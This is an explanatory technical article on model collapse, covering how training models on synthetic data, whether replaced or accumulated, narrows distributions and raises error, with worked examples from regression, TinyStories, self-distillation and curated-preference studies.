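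Simple narrowing does not predict inventions such as a yellow-tailed jackrabbit, because a model that only counts examples can repeat only what appears in its training data. A neural network can assign probability to text outside the original distribution, and later models are then trained on that text as if it were real data. Errors of representation and training, which the discrete theory leaves out, are the more likely cause.

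Much of the generated text was also repetitive, so repetition may have caused the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a penalty of 2.0 on repeated text. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, and the models were at least as prone to collapse. Repetition is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but the penalty also distorted the output by forcing the models to produce continuations to which they assigned lower probability.

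*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports recursive training with random sampling instead of beam search. Entropy fell well before the usual validation measures got worse, so a developer who watched only those measures would have noticed the problem late. The sampling also trimmed the tail by design, because its top-p cutoff of 0.9 dropped the least likely tokens, up to about a tenth of the total probability, at each step.

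### The same noise in reinforcement learning

Chance can also narrow a single model during post-training. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study iterative self-distillation, in which a model samples answers, takes a small training step towards them, and then samples again after the update. The procedure is equivalent to reinforcement learning that gives every answer a reward of 1, so no answer is favoured over another and the average update is exactly zero.

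Take a model with two possible answers, one at 75% and the other at 25%, and a single parameter that sets the log-odds between them. Sampling the common answer moves the parameter a little in its favour. Sampling the rare one moves it three times as far the other way, but happens a third as often, so the movements cancel on average. Their effects on entropy do not cancel. With a learning rate of 0.4 and a starting entropy of 0.811 bits, one step gives:

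| Reward for every answer | Entropy if the common answer comes up (75%) | Entropy if the rare answer comes up (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.781 | 0.894 | 0.809 |
| −1 | 0.840 | 0.718 | 0.810 |

Entropy falls on average because its curve bends downwards here, so a move towards concentration lowers entropy more than an equal move towards evenness raises it. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that if entropy is concave (bends downwards) along every possible update from the current parameters, its expected value after the update is no higher than before. It is strictly lower if the concavity is strict and the updates are noisy.

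The condition does not always hold. In the two-answer example, entropy is concave only while the favourite's probability is below about 82%, so the theorem gives no guarantee beyond that point. Huang and colleagues do not show that the condition holds throughout the training of a real language model. Expected entropy falls for the same reason in the counting model, but without this condition, because entropy is always concave in the probabilities themselves and each outcome's expected probability stays constant.

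The table's second row corresponds to Huang and colleagues' most surprising experiment, which punishes every sampled answer. This usually spreads the probability out, since common answers get punished most often. But when a rare answer comes up, the punishment lowers its probability so sharply that entropy still falls on average. They tested both versions of the reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with grade-school maths problems. Under the reversed reward, entropy often rose in single steps, but the rarer drops were large, as the theory predicts. They used one random seed, which is weak evidence for a claim about rare events.

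Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also has sampling noise, but its target stays fixed, so later updates can correct a random shift in the model. In self-distillation, the target changes with the model, so the shift becomes part of what the model learns from next. Model collapse in the replace setting works the same way, except that each generation is a new model.

Reinforcement learning with real rewards also samples from a model that changes during training. Its average update is not zero, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But correct answers that earn the same reward are similar to the answers in self-distillation, because an ideal update would not change their relative probabilities. Huang and colleagues argue that noise gradually destroys this balance in practice. If so, part of the mode collapse seen in reinforcement learning comes from the same chance losses as model collapse,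 and not only from differences in reward.

Their evidence comes from methods that reduce the noise by comparing each reward with a baseline, such as the average for a group of answers. In otherwise identical runs, these methods slowed the fall in entropy, and rewards on the training set ended up similar. But part of the fall in entropy may come from the model making fewer mistakes, since wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of right ones.

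Huang and colleagues therefore propose penalizing only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so that the model can make wrong answers rarer without being penalized. In training on competition maths problems, this penalty at a strength of 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty at 0.3, and the model was more accurate.

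## What accumulating synthetic data prevents, and what it does not

The losses in the replace setting build up because each model trains only on the newest text. Web pages usually stay online, though, so developers who collect web data get old human text along with new synthetic text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this accumulate setting, in which each generation adds its output to a pool that still contains the real data. They found that test error, the average error on real data the model hasn't seen, can stop growing.

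### Why the error levels off

Their proof concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from d input numbers by giving each input a weight. Real labels also contain random noise with variance σ². The first model fits its weights to T real examples by least squares. It then labels the same inputs itself, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model trains on those labels. Leaving aside the noise in the test labels, the expected test error after n generations is

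replace: c × n

accumulate: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds c × π²/6,

where c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model.

The squares come from averaging. Let ŵₙ be the weights of model n, and let eₙ be the error that the noise in batch n would cause in a model fitted to that batch alone. Fitting n batches together gives the average of the n separate fits. The first n − 1 fits average to ŵₙ₋₁, and the newest batch, which model n − 1 labelled, gives ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore

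ŵₙ = ((n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ)/n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

When data accumulates, only 1/n of eₙ goes into the new weights, whereas all of it does when data is replaced. Because the errors are independent, their squares add, so eₙ contributes c/n² to the test error instead of c.

| Test error when c = 0.1 | 1 generation | 10 | 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | no limit |
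| Growing, purely synthetic | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | no limit |
| Accumulate | 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

Later models in the accumulate setting also see more data, so the middle row controls for dataset size. In this control, model n trains on nT examples, all from model n − 1. Each generation then adds c/n, so the total still grows, but only like the logarithm of n. To match the last row, a purely synthetic dataset would have to grow like n². According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), datasets must grow even faster when the estimates are biased.

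### What happened to stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained small transformers, the usual kind of language model, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens in all. In each generation, the latest model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and a new model trained from scratch. Converted from the reported losses, the perplexities were:

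| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters, 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2, 9M parameters, 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters, 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not tested |

Perplexity fell slightly under accumulation, although the formula predicts a small rise. This is probably because each model made only one pass through its data, so a larger pool meant more training steps. In the control, where the dataset grew but was purely synthetic, the small GPT-2 model's perplexity reached 8.8 by the fourth generation, which is consistent with the theory.

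GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The experiment can still test whether models stay close to their original data, but stories at a kindergarten reading level contain far fewer rare words and ideas for a model to forget than the web does. Average loss can also barely change when a model forgets rare material. If a model's loss doubled from 2 to 4 on one story in a thousand, its average loss would rise by 0.002, too little to show at the two decimal places reported.

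The researchers got a similar result with diffusion models that generate the shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, test loss stayed roughly constant when data accumulated and rose when new data replaced the old, with most of the rise in the first synthetic generation.

Autoencoders trained on photographs of faces did less well. Their error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still differed in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have mostly disappeared. The autoencoders could still reproduce glasses and hats accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so a test of reconstruction alone would have missed the change.

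### Bounded error and lasting damage

How good a bounded error is depends on what it is compared with. After ten generations of accumulation, the error in the example is 0.155. Discarding the nine synthetic batches would lower it to 0.1, and replacing them with real data would lower it to less than 0.01. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines collapse as an error significantly above what the same amount of real data would give. The accumulating model has collapsed by that definition, but not by that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who require the error to grow without limit.

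A more direct objection comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. (Three of them had suggested the control with a growing synthetic dataset.) They also study linear regression, but with one round of training on mixed data. When examples greatly outnumber weights, the test error is roughly

σ²d/N + s²m,

where N is the total number of examples, s is the synthetic share and m is the mismatch, meaning the average squared difference between the true rule's predictions and those of the rule behind the synthetic labels. More data reduces only the first term. Unless s shrinks towards zero, the error levels off at s²m, and larger datasets stop helping.

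Dohmatob and colleagues warn that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to create this floor. The damage is small, however, because the floor scales with the square of the share. With σ² and m both equal to one, a 1% share puts the floor at 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per weight. A 10% share puts the floor at 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at 100 examples per weight. In their language-model experiment, they mixed children's stories with imitations by a GPT-2 model, and perplexity improved more slowly as the data grew. They expected a plateau eventually but did not reach one.

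The two results may seem to conflict, because the synthetic share approaches 100% in the accumulate setting. But they make different assumptions about the mismatch m. Gerstgrasser and colleagues treat it as the sampling error of earlier models, which shrinks as T grows, while Dohmatob and colleagues hold it fixed however much data there is. The disagreement is therefore about whether the faults in synthetic data are random errors, which larger samples reduce, or systematic errors, which larger samples don't reduce.

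Both kinds seem to occur in practice. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports large-scale experiments with a single round of synthetic data. Mixing rephrased web text with natural text did not make models worse at the scales tested, but textbook-style synthetic text often did, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

### How much real data the tail needs

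Borkar proves that if each generation draws a fixed share of its samples from the real distribution, however small, then in the long run the models' distributions, averaged over possible training histories, equal the real one. But any one model can still be far from the real distribution.

In the counting model from the previous section, suppose a cat name has a true share of 0.1% and each list of 1,000 names includes 100 fresh real entries. In the long run, the name's average share is still 0.1%, but it is missing from about two-thirds of the lists, compared with 37% of purely real lists. The real entries keep reintroducing the name, but chance often removes it again. This may explain why *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that developers must limit the amount of synthetic data to stay close to the original distribution, even though Borkar shows that any share of real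 data preserves the average.

Accumulation protects such a name better because the original entries stay in the pool. In the counting model, a name that was there at the start can become rarer but cannot disappear. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, as the missing glasses suggest.

Zhang and colleagues measured the risk to a rare group of points when small diffusion models were trained on points in a plane. Each round used 128 examples, 40 of them real and new, and the rare group was meant to be 5% of the data. The researchers added random noise to every synthetic example. After six rounds, the dense core of the rare group had fallen below half its proper share in about 26% of runs. When they put the same total noise variance on only a quarter of the synthetic examples, the figure was 52%. The risk to the wider region around the core was mostly low, because noise also pushed common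 points into it. The datasets were tiny and did not accumulate, but the results show that making about a third of the data real and new doesn't necessarily protect a rare group's typical members.

### Bias adds up where noise averages out

So far, apart from the runs at temperature 0.3, each model's samples have mostly been faithful, with errors in no consistent direction. If every synthetic batch instead shifts the weights by the same amount b on average, accumulating data slows the drift but does not stop it. In the accumulate setting, generation n adds b/n, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n grows without bound. The weights have moved by about 1.9b after 10 generations and 4.2b after 100, compared with 9b and 99b in the replace setting.

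Training each model on a fixed share of fresh real data stops the shift from growing indefinitely. If that share is a, the rest is the newest synthetic data, and each generation adds a shift of b, the total shift settles at b(1 − a)/a. That is 9b when a is 10%, and b when a is 50%.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion for bell curves. Without selection, accumulation preserves nearly all the variance. With 100 points per generation, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original. They then add a filter that keeps only the samples closest to some target. The variance then shrinks to zero even under accumulation, because the real data make up an ever smaller share of the pool. A hospital might apply such a filter by checking synthetic records against its own patients, which would reject realistic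 records of people it rarely treats.

Sampling settings that leave out unlikely text also create a bias. *A Tale of Tails*, an earlier paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, analyses synthetic data that lack this tail of unlikely text. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary of the paper, enough real data overcomes the problem, but no amount of purely synthetic data can restore the rate at which models improve with real data.

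Suppose the cat name Gasket appears five times in a real list of 100,000 names, and an assistant that never suggests it adds another 900,000. The five entries remain, but Gasket's share falls from one in 20,000 to one in 200,000, and it keeps falling as more of the assistant's names are added. The TinyStories runs at temperature 0.3 had a milder form of this bias, and accumulation kept their average loss low, but a quarter of the pool was still original by the fourth generation.

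### Training on what people choose

People also select which outputs to publish. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe this selection mathematically. A model produces K candidates, and a person picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the reward of candidate y. The next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies every output's probability by exp(r(y)) and rescales the result, so after t rounds

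pₜ(y) = p₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z.

This is the RLHF optimum with β = 1/t. For the three answers in the earlier table on preference training, ten rounds of selection would produce the row for β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds would produce the row for β = 0.01, without any reinforcement learning. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another. The process is slower with few candidates because a round can multiply an output's probability by at most K. Image generators such as Midjourney typically offer four candidates.

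Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a generator of small pictures in ten categories. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the selection favoured pictures that a classifier scored as likely planes, the generator ended up producing almost only planes. In another run, the selection favoured pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the category. The categories' shares still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some categories than for others.

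Real data limited the damage in a run where they made up two thirds of the training set. The categories stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded if the selected synthetic data make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of candidates. For four candidates and a 10% synthetic share, the bound is about 0.6 bits.

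### Narrow text in a growing pool

For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026. Among the pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. The detector makes mistakes, and Pew set the threshold low enough to count human text that AI had edited.

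The AI share is lower across the whole web (10%) than among new pages (35%) because older human pages are still there. If the share among new pages stayed at 35%, the share of the whole web would approach 35%, not 100%. The accumulate experiments add no new real data after the start, so in this respect they are too pessimistic. However, they also treat synthetic text as a faithful sample, which is too optimistic. Much of the AI text on the web probably comes from post-trained assistants, whose answers are narrow for reasons that larger samples don't remove.

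Text from many different assistants might partly make up for this. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed dataset among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models and retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model had the lowest perplexity at first, but four models had the best average over all ten rounds. Using several models also helped more than replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text. But these models differed only in their training data. Assistants trained on similar preferences may share the same favourite answers, in which case pooling their text would help less.

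A path to real data doesn't always protect a model from collapse. Wu and colleagues describe a network of models that learn from one another's newest outputs. In this network, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even if that second model also learns from a stable source.

Preference training narrows answers after pretraining, so better pretraining data can't undo it. The three answers from the earlier table show the difference. Suppose every assistant goes through post-training with the same rewards and β = 0.1, and 35% of the next base model's data comes from the latest assistant:

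| | Base model: A, B, C | Assistant: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.002 |
| Long run, 65% real data | 0.55, 0.32, 0.13 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.001 |
| Tenth generation, no real data | 0.9999, 0.0001, almost 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 |

The calculation leaves out sampling noise and any filtering by developers. Real data keeps the base model fairly broad and stops the two stages from compounding without limit. But the assistant's answers are already narrow in the first generation, even though its base model was trained only on real data, and each later round of post-training narrows them again. A developer who wants a more varied assistant has to change the post-training or the way people prompt the model.
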